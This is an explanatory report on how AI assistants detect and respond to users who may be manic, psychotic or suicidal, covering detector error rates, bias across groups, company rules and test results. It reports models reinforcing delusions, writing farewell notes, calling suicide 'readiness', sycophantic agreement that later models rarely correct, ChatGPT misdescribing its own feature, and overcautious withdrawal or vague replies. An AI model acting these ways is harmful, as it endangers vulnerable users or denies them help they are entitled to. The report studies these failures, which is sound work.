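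Comparing people's messages with their own earlier ones accounts for most stable differences between people, but not for temporary changes. Three glasses of wine, a new sedative or typing one-handed on a train can make someone's writing worse than usual, as a bad night's sleep might. A bilingual user may also switch to their weaker language for a work email. The comparison can also miss long-term sleep deprivation. If a new parent has slept badly for as long as the assistant has stored their chats, they were also tired when they wrote the earlier messages.

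### Tired or rested

Sleep is still worth asking about because, as noted earlier, disturbed sleep is the most robust early symptom of mania. It is important to find out whether the person needs less sleep or isn't getting the sleep they need. Someone with insomnia has the chance to sleep but can't, and feels worn out the next day. A nurse on a double shift has had no chance to sleep and is also tired. Someone entering a manic episode, however, may sleep for three hours and get up full of energy.

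Asking "How do you feel after so little sleep?" can separate the manic pattern from the other two. If the tide-table user says they are exhausted and desperate to switch off, insomnia or overwork becomes more likely, whereas feeling better than ever makes mania more likely, particularly alongside the grand discovery and the resignation letter. The open wording avoids suggesting an answer. The question also avoids some of the problems with self-report in mania, because a user who doesn't realise anything is wrong has no reason to hide feeling wonderful.

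A user's answer about feeling tired is not conclusive. Two of the healthy women in the voice study reported feeling less sleepy after the short nights than before them. Caffeine, other stimulants and excitement about a deadline can all hide tiredness. Waters and colleagues found that about three days awake can cause delusions even in healthy people, so a user who feels exhausted may still be at risk.

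It is unclear whether an assistant would ask about sleep. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to share its concerns if it notices signs of mania, but doesn't list the signs or mention sleep. It also tells Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis. That phrase probably refers to questions about suicidal plans and intent, but a model could interpret it to include questions about sleep.

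## How often a warning is correct, and for whom

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a crisis in a given week. The counts in this table are based on its totals at the time: about 800 million users and, as Gizmodo reported, 18 billion messages a week.

| Possible sign | Share of users | Users | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
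| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The same user can appear in more than one row. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

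OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases, but it publishes neither its precision nor its recall. It warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates.

### Is 0.07% too low?

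Critics objected that psychosis and mania are at least ten times as common as this in the general population. If so, OpenAI's detector misses most cases, or people who are ill rarely show it in their messages, or they use ChatGPT less than other people do.

But figures for how many people have a disorder include many who are currently well. In the Swiss cohort described earlier, 5.4% of people had had a manic episode by about age 50. Suppose each of them had three eight-week episodes between the ages of 18 and 50. They would have been manic for 24 of about 1,660 weeks, so in an average week about 0.08% of the population would be manic. With ten twelve-week episodes, it would be 0.39%. These episode counts and lengths are invented, and counting people with long-lasting psychosis would raise both percentages. OpenAI's figure therefore probably underestimates how many users are ill, though perhaps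 by less than the critics think.

The suicide figure is easier to reconcile with official statistics. The US figures cited earlier imply that about 1.4% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year. If each planned for six weeks, about 0.16% of adults would be planning suicide in an average week, close to OpenAI's 0.15%. If each planned for only one week, it would be 0.03%. However, ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of US adults, and many people with a plan would never mention it to a chatbot.

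Another company's study, by Sharma and colleagues, found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of Claude conversations. The number is similar, but it is a share of conversations rather than users, and it can include chats that leave a healthy person with a badly false belief.

### From error rates to predictive value

Suppose that *N* people use an assistant and that a share *p* of them have the condition. The detector correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity people and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). The share of flags that are correct is then the formula given earlier, because *N* cancels. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

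odds that a flag is correct = *p* / (1 − *p*) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The term *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that a user has the condition before anyone has read their messages. The other term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the detector flags an ill user than a healthy one.

If the true prevalence is 0.07%, the starting odds are about 1 to 1,430. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 90, which improves the odds to about 1 to 16. Among 800 million users, 560,000 would be ill and the detector would flag 504,000 of them. The rest of this table depends on its specificity:

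| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 504,000 | 799,440 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 504,000 | 79,944 | 86% |

Higher sensitivity would barely raise the predictive value. At 99% specificity, even if a detector caught every ill user, only 6.5% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector in the table would need a specificity of about 99.94%.

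A small test can't establish a specificity that high. To be reasonably confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.07% of healthy users, researchers would have to test it on about 4,300 of them and get no false alarms. Several of the tests in earlier sections included no healthy users.

Developers sometimes report how often a model agrees with human labellers, but this measure is even less informative when a condition is rare. In a 2025 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic accepted automated labels once Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80% of the time. That threshold may be good enough for common topics, but for a state that affects 0.07% of users, a detector that flagged nobody would reach 99.93% agreement.

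### Working backwards from a count

If 0.07% is simply the share of users that OpenAI's detector flagged, the detector can't have a specificity of 99%, because it would then have flagged about 1% of users even if nobody was ill. In general, the share of users that a detector flags, *r*, is

*r* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

There can't be more false flags than flags in total, so the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) is at most *r* / (1 − *p*), which is only slightly more than *r* when the condition is rare. OpenAI's false-positive rate would therefore be at most about 0.07%, and its specificity at least about 99.93%.

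The true prevalence is still unknown. Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It works only for a detector that does better than guessing, so that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. All of these detectors would flag 0.07% of users:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
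|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.078% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 29% |
| Any | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |

If the critics are right that the true rate is ten times OpenAI's figure, OpenAI's detector may resemble the one with 10% sensitivity. Nobody outside the company can tell, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its detector misses a case or whether it has already corrected the 0.07%.

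Even published error rates may not be comparable across companies. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to search 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations for mental health content. It found some, however peripheral, in 4.90% of them, but an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in only 0.21%. Estimates from different companies can therefore differ more than twentyfold just because the companies count different things.

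To check the classifier, two people labelled 370 of the conversations and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 94%, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.65 out of 1. Judged against the final labels, the classifier flagged 87% of the conversations it should have flagged (sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged (specificity). Of the conversations it flagged, 67% were flagged correctly (positive predictive value).

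With these rates and the 4.90%, the correction gives an impossible prevalence of −0.1%, because a false-positive rate of 5% would by itself account for every conversation the classifier flagged. Most likely, the classifier made fewer false alarms in the full dataset than in the check, which included only about 330 conversations unrelated to mental health. If its true specificity was 97%, which a check of that size can't rule out, the prevalence would be 2.3% and only about 40% of the flags would be correct. McBain and colleagues give a range of 4.84% to 4.95% for their broad estimate, but this covers only sampling error, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about the classifier.

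The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) gives some outside evidence on the sensitivity of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. This result would be very unlikely if each account had even a one in four chance of triggering an alert.

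OpenAI disputes the test because alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and most of the tests may have finished before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that ran the assessment, replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. It said that no account produced a prompt alert, and that the only accounts to produce any had built up weeks of sensitive conversations. If the system waits for repeated signs, that would reduce false alarms but make the alerts useless in a sudden crisis. The test can't show whether the classifier failed to recognise the messages or recognised them without triggering an alert.

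### Repeated checks

A detector that reads every message has many chances to make a mistake about the same person. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of a healthy user's messages, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, the chance of at least one false warning over 200 messages is about 18%. OpenAI's totals imply an average of 22 or 23 messages per user per week, so an average user would send 200 in about nine weeks. Over a year, the chance would be 69%.

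Real mistakes aren't independent, because whatever caused one false positive is often still there in the next message. A novelist might write about a suicidal character for a whole chapter, and someone might joke every week about dying over homework. In the most extreme case, one healthy user in a thousand would trigger the detector with every message, and no other healthy user ever would. The false-positive rate per message would still be 0.1%, but after 200 messages the detector would have wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy users, 200 times each, instead of the 18% expected if mistakes were independent.

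OpenAI's figures suggest that its flags cluster among certain users. If the 1.8 million messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across users, nearly all would come from different people, and about 0.22% of users would have sent one. OpenAI reports that 0.07% of users sent such messages, which averages about three each. This comparison assumes that OpenAI counts a user after one message. Clustering doesn't show that the flags are correct, since a person who is ill and a novelist would both send several flagged messages.

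Repetition also helps a detector find true cases. If it recognises only 30% of a suicidal user's relevant messages, and each detection is independent, it has a 97% probability of catching at least one of ten such messages. Repetition does not help it detect users who never mention their state, however long they write.

A second check on flagged users can remove most of the false alarms. In the example with 99% specificity, suppose a second detector with the same accuracy rereads only the flagged users' conversations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. It keeps about 454,000 of the correct flags but only 80,000 of the 8 million false ones. Predictive value rises from 6% to 85%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. If the second detector instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 4 million remain and predictive value is only 10%.

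A useful second check therefore needs different evidence or a different way of reading the same evidence. Running the same model on the same words again will mostly repeat its mistakes. Asking the tide-table user how they feel after three days awake is better because their answer adds new information.

People can also review flags, but there may be far too many to check. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. If a reviewer needed five minutes per flag, the 8.5 million flags in the example would take about 17,700 people working full time. A specificity of 99.9% would reduce that to about 2,700.

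### Who gets the wrong flags

Mistakes that recur for one person can also recur for everyone who writes like them. The clearest evidence concerns race and depression. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 English speakers in the United States, half Black and half White, and matched the groups for age and gender. Participants shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

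Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the best-known markers of depression in text. White participants with more severe depression used these words more often, but among Black participants, who used them more overall, their use was unrelated to depression. A detector that counted "I" and applied one threshold to everyone would therefore flag Black users more often, and those flags would be unrelated to whether they were depressed.

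The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| Trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training the detector on data from Black participants, the usual remedy when a detector fails a group, didn't help, although the two training sets were about the same size. Models built on BERT, an early language model, did no better for these participants.

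Suppose a detector is meant to find the most depressed tenth of each group, and it flags the tenth with the highest predicted scores. If the scores follow bell curves, about 26% of the flags would be correct with a correlation of 0.39, and about 15% with a correlation of 0.13. Flagging people at random would be correct 10% of the time.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers they didn't examine. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the result may have more to do with Facebook, where posts are public and people who face discrimination have more reason to keep mental illness private. A conversation with a chatbot is longer and feels less exposed to judgement, and newer models have learned from a far wider range of text than BERT. These are good reasons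 not to apply the correlations to assistants, but someone would still have to test whether assistants detect depression equally well in both groups. De Freitas also notes that many apps respond better to explicit statements such as "I want to cut myself" than to vague ones, so any group that tends to speak indirectly about distress could get worse results.

Markers of depression can also reflect hardship. Mayor and Bietti (2023), in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, analysed about 30 million tweets from 1,069 US counties. Words associated with depression were more common in counties with more deprivation and larger ethnic minority populations. Depression may itself be more common in those places, and county averages can't show which individuals were unwell. But a detector that relies on such words would probably flag people in poor areas more often,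 whether or not the flags were correct.

Differences between languages can be much larger than the effect of depression. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* (2025) compared depressed and healthy speakers of English, Italian and Russian. Scores for the use of long words averaged 19.4 in healthy speakers and 17.7 in depressed ones, but 24.7 in Russian speakers and 11.6 in English speakers. On another measure, healthy English speakers averaged 157 and depressed ones 131, while healthy Russian speakers averaged 111. A threshold halfway between the two English averages would label the average healthy Russian or Italian speaker depressed. Some of these differences may be artefacts of the software or the transcripts. The Russian speakers supposedly averaged 69 words per sentence, compared with 13 for the English speakers, probably more because of punctuation than because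 of differences in speech.

These comparisons were all between languages, so the results don't show how a detector treats someone writing English as a second language. Such a writer might sound flat or abrupt because their English vocabulary is limited.

A detector can also fail when the same kind of person writes in a different setting. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, a 2026 study of young adults, found that symptoms were related to how people described bad memories but not good ones. A model trained on a depression forum, where people mostly describe bad experiences, might therefore detect few signs of depression when the same people ask an assistant for help with a spreadsheet. The probes trained on artificial prompts similarly failed on natural conversations.

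There are good reasons to expect errors for several other groups, but little research has measured how often they occur. A detector could mistake an autistic user's thousands of careful words about one subject for mania, or miss the distress of an autistic user who describes a real crisis very plainly. Slang in an unfamiliar dialect can look like disordered speech. A user who writes that God spoke to them in prayer may be using an ordinary expression from their church. Llama-3.1-8B's mistake about the woman who wanted to burn sage is only weak evidence that the model treats religious users worse than others, because it flagged most non-delusional messages.

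OpenAI's estimates can't fill this gap because they combine all users. McBain and colleagues used a classifier based on a newer kind of model than BERT, but their dataset contains little information about the people who wrote the messages.

Even if a detector had the same error rates in every group, its flags would be correct more often in groups where more people are ill. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, 39% of flags are correct in a group where 0.07% of people are ill, and 65% are correct in a group where 0.21% are. An operator could set a different threshold for each group to equalize the share of correct flags, but then the error rates would differ.

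Measuring those error rates is difficult for any group. At a prevalence of 0.07%, researchers would have to assess about 143,000 randomly chosen members of a group to find 100 who were ill. A study like the one suggested earlier for mania, with enough patients and healthy users from each group, would be more practical.

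## What assistants do when they suspect a user is unwell

An assistant that suspects mania in the tide-table user could write the resignation letter anyway and add a kind word about sleep. It could also say that it is worried, or suggest leaving the letter until next week. The company that runs the assistant can step in too, for example by showing a helpline number or alerting somebody the user knows. These responses run roughly from mild to strong:

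| Response | What triggers it | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Change of tone | The model, as it writes | Usually nothing |
| Expressed concern | The model | The concern itself |
| Break reminder | A long session | The reminder |
| Helpline banner | On Claude.ai, a separate classifier | The banner |
| Withheld information | The model, following the developer's rules | Sometimes nothing |
| Rerouting to another model | In ChatGPT, a sensitive conversation | Possibly nothing |
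| Alert to a chosen contact | In ChatGPT, signs of a serious safety risk | The user has agreed in advance |
| Human review | Usually a flag | Possibly nothing |
| Emergency services | The user, or a helpline the user contacts | Varies |

### Claude's instructions

In its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to put a distressed user's wellbeing ahead of the task, because a fluent and relevant answer can still do harm. If Claude notices signs of mania, psychosis or dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) in a user who seems unaware of them, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved and share its concerns openly. It can suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, and can sympathise with the user's feelings without agreeing with the beliefs.

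Anthropic adds that Claude should not treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. If the tide-table user thinks twelve earthquakes are enough to test the method and Claude thinks they are too few, that is a disagreement about statistics. But the prompt doesn't define "reasonable", so Claude has to decide which disagreements are reasonable.

The instructions differ between models. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) instructs that model to avoid claims about anyone's mental state and not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned, but also to share concerns about possible mania. Claude can follow all of these instructions by sticking to what the user has reported. For example, it can say that three days without sleep is a worrying time to give up a salary, without calling the user manic. The Opus 5 prompt contains only the narrower rule that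 Claude cannot diagnose anyone. The Fable 5.1 prompt, however, lacks the rule, described earlier, against safety assessment questions. Anthropic may have written these differences to suit each model's tendencies, but a user who switches models could encounter different rules on the same day.

Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish.

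Some of the Opus 5 rules require Claude to withhold information. If someone mentions emotional distress and asks about bridges, tall buildings or medications in a way that could help them harm themselves, Claude should address the distress instead of answering the question. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise figures for diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. A user who mentions skipping meals and later asks for a marathon training plan should therefore get one without distances or calorie targets. When Claude raises a concern, it should also avoid going back over the conversation, so the user may notice that the advice has become vague without learning which message caused it.

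Anthropic also tells Claude that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". This instruction appears among the rules on refusing requests, so Anthropic probably meant it mainly for misuse. But a conversation with someone in distress can also feel "off", and short replies could make that person feel rejected.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on users' mental health to its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Under this guidance, the models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. They should also support users' relationships with other people.

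OpenAI gives a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply states plainly that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the user's fear, suggests slow breathing and asks whether they feel able to talk to a professional, friend or relative. It also mentions 988, the US crisis line, but names no diagnosis. The reply contradicts the belief more directly than Claude's instructions require.

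A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to people's circumstances, and that supporting agency means strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care and agency can conflict when a user may be unwell, because ChatGPT then has a reason to hesitate over the resignation letter as well as a reason to write it.

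Under the new Model Spec, ChatGPT should probably write the letter. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model can mention consequences the user may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. ChatGPT could therefore ask whether the tide-table user wants to sleep first, and write the letter if they say no.

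This approach relies on the user's ability to reflect, which mania can impair. The angry email is an easy case because most people can see the point of waiting once someone mentions it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the reorganisation probably didn't overturn the 2025 rules on delusion and mania.

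Companies also have their own interests in how a model responds. OpenAI (2025, October edition) lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, along with preventing serious harm to users. A helpline message can serve both goals, even when it does little for the person reading it.

Google has described its approach in more general terms. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director there, is quoted in Axios' *Study* saying that Google has long helped people find crisis support and is applying the same approach to its AI tools. She doesn't explain in that statement what Gemini, Google's assistant, should do if it suspects a user is manic.

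### Changes made outside the reply

When Anthropic's classifier triggers the helpline banner on Claude.ai, the user can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or look up services in their country. Anthropic gets these resources from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of verified services in more than 170 countries. The user can ignore the banner, and Claude can still answer the question.

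ChatGPT's break reminders are also visible. OpenAI describes them as gentle reminders during long sessions, so session length seems to trigger them rather than a judgement about the user. A rested programmer could therefore get the same reminder as someone on a third night without sleep.

Rerouting is harder for users to notice than Claude's bedtime reminders, which some users disliked but could at least see. In an October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but it didn't say whether ChatGPT tells the user. Someone who picked a model because they liked its manner could find that the replies change just after they write something painful, and they might reasonably take the change as a reaction to what they disclosed.

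Anthropic handles another kind of rerouting more openly. Its safeguards sometimes reroute requests for its Fable models to Opus 5, for reasons such as cybersecurity risk. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that this may confuse the user and gives it an explanation to pass on. A developer could do the same when it reroutes someone for mental health reasons, but the explanation would need more careful wording because it would also reveal that the user is suspected of being unwell.

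Claude's long-conversation reminder can also change a chat for no reason the user can see. Anthropic adds this text to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. There is good evidence that repeating instructions helps. In the study by Kalinich and colleagues, it recovered most of the accuracy that models lost in long therapy transcripts. But the published prompt describes the reminder's purpose without giving its wording. A user who finds Claude more wary after two hundred messages can't tell whether the cause was something they wrote, the length of the chat or the added text.

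### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional ChatGPT feature that can alert someone the user knows. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes how Trusted Contact works:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names a contact. They have to do this before the feature can help in a crisis.
2. During typed conversations, ChatGPT looks for signs of serious risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time. The feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations.
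3. If ChatGPT detects a serious safety risk, it alerts the contact.
4. If the user hasn't named anyone, no alert goes out. ChatGPT can still encourage the user to call a loved one or 988.

NPR found that users may never hear about the feature. Its reporter, her editor and several other users had received no notice of it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When they asked ChatGPT about the feature, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted. They were using voice mode, where the feature isn't available, which might explain the wrong answer but not why nothing appeared during sign-up. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone typing about suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

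Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, found the feature's steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

Low enrolment would limit the feature even if detection were perfect:

share of at-risk users whose contact gets an alert = share who have named a contact × sensitivity for those users

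Suppose that 5% of at-risk users have named a contact and that ChatGPT detects 90% of their crises. The alerts would cover 4.5% of at-risk users, and a perfect detector would raise this only to 5%. If OpenAI doubled enrolment by mentioning the feature at sign-up, coverage would rise to 9%. These figures are invented because OpenAI reports "good adoption" without giving a number.

The people who enrol may also differ from those who don't. In focus groups run by Whiteside and her colleagues, people from peer support groups liked the idea of choosing a contact while thinking clearly. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which gives them a reason not to name a contact. Trusted Contact may therefore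 work best for people who already have some support, and it does nothing for someone with nobody to name.

### Human review and emergency services

A person can read a flagged conversation without changing anything in the chat, so the user may never know that someone read it. Since the small OpenAI team described earlier could not keep up, staff probably see only a fraction of the conversations that a classifier flags.

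Review can also end with the user losing access to the assistant, although the example here concerns age rather than illness. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18 because it considers younger people more vulnerable to harm from chatbots. If a user says they are younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It is also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is under 18.

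Anthropic's published instructions on wellbeing don't tell Claude to contact emergency services. Claude can direct the user to a helpline, which might involve the authorities in some circumstances. Anthropic therefore tells Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the authorities' involvement, so Claude can't promise a user who fears a police visit that calling won't lead to one.

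Some users have had a bad experience with crisis services. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to acknowledge the experience and keep offering resources, without agreeing that the user should avoid help in the future. Claude has only the user's account of what happened, so it can't judge whether another service would treat them better.

### What models do in tests

Written rules are weak evidence of behaviour, since a model may not follow them or may not detect when they apply. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tested how models behave in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. According to Axios, the simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce measured 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic.

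Transluce found that leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that the study covered 77 model versions and that older models reinforced delusional thinking in up to 82% of simulated conversations. But most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

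Helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the user's farewell note. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass such a reply. Transluce's simulated users were unwell, so its study, like several described earlier, can't measure false alarms.

Assistants from different companies can respond very differently. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a 2026 study in which researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models on a simulated patient with psychosis. xAI's Grok presented suicide as "readiness", while Claude urged the patient to log off and GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the delusion.

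Risk can also build up over a conversation even when no single reply is terrible. SIM-VAIL is an auditing method that gives each simulated user a psychiatric vulnerability and an aim, such as getting help with a risky plan. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on 810 of these conversations. Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with psychosis and mania and least common with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It peaked when users wanted glorification of an extreme state, emotional dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions, and it grew as the conversations went on. Validation and reassurance, which usually seem kind, could add to the risk.

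The tide-table user meets two of these conditions, possible mania and a risky request. If an assistant praised the theory for two hours, the user would find its later doubts about the resignation harder to believe. According to a passage epachesky quotes in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, newer models did better in SIM-VAIL, but most of the nine chatbots still behaved in concerning ways.

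VERA-MH, another automated evaluation, focuses on suicide risk. Its simulated users vary in how much danger they are in and how openly they disclose it, and its developers compared its safety ratings with those of clinicians. epachesky mentions that Flourish, a wellness app, reports having the highest VERA-MH score and cites it as a sign of safety. A high score on a test of suicide risk doesn't show how an app would handle mania. In another benchmark, mPACT, trained psychologists hold long conversations with the chatbots. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the chatbots struggled with indirect signs of risk. Mpathic, the company behind mPACT, also sells advice to AI companies on improving their models.

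Anthropic's own tests show how much a score depends on the length and history of a conversation. The table gives the share of cases about suicide or self-harm in which it judged the response appropriate:

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Longer conversation | Continuing a real conversation with an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
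| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

These models perform similarly on single messages but differ widely in longer tests. They did much worse when Anthropic had them continue older conversations in which Claude may have flattered or agreed with the user. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in 37% because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which users could find excessive. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

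Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were in some respects worse than earlier models at discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely fixed the problem by changing the Claude.ai system prompt. Apps that other companies build on Claude don't receive those changes, so they could still have the problem unless their developers write suitable instructions. Anthropic later found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in an evaluation that included wellbeing.

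In OpenAI's automated scoring, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired mental health responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The automated and clinician results aren't directly comparable because they use different earlier models as baselines.

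The 92% measures agreement with OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. OpenAI used the same network of clinicians to write ideal replies and to rate the models, so the raters may have helped set the standard they were applying. Even then, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a reply can follow every rule and still seem wrong to a competent psychiatrist.

One point of disagreement is how long an assistant should keep talking. The clinical evaluation of suicide-risk responses mentioned earlier found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, withdrew from the conversation as users disclosed more risk. This could easily teach users to disclose less. But an assistant that is always ready to talk may encourage dependence. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 had rules against inviting the user to keep talking or repeating that Claude was willing to talk. Willison found that Anthropic dropped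 these rules for Fable 5.1. A sensible middle course would be for the assistant to stay in the conversation while the user contacts someone else.

### The same request with a disclosure

Researchers could measure how a suspicion of illness changes a model's responses by sending the same request twice, adding only a sentence such as "I have bipolar disorder" the second time. They would count refusals and ask raters to compare the quality of the answers without knowing which ones followed the disclosure. If the disclosure raised the refusal rate from 2% to 4%, a study would need about 1,100 requests in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

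Aquilina and colleagues come close to this with matched conversations, in which they found OLMo-3-7B less helpful to delusional users. SIM-VAIL also lets researchers compare users who have the same aim but different conditions. In both cases, though, the condition changes much of what the user writes, so the model may be reacting to the strange content of the messages and not to any conclusion that the user is ill.

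Anthropic's Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests about subjects such as suicide prevention research. The topic alone therefore rarely causes a refusal, but this rate doesn't measure what happens when someone discloses an illness and then asks for help with something unrelated.

A user's disclosure of a diagnosis sometimes should change the answer. Someone who takes lithium should get different advice about dehydration before a marathon, because losing fluid can raise the level of the drug in their blood, but they should get the usual help with a spreadsheet. A good experiment would therefore include both kinds of request and score them separately. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer differently in cases of disordered eating, but its published instructions contain no similar rule for a user who mentions bipolar disorder. If Claude became more reluctant to help that user with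 a spreadsheet, the cause would probably be its training or an unpublished instruction.

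## The costs of missed cases and false alarms

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT outright that she was having suicidal thoughts. She died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. Much of the text was about recipes and job applications, but Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to have ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry.

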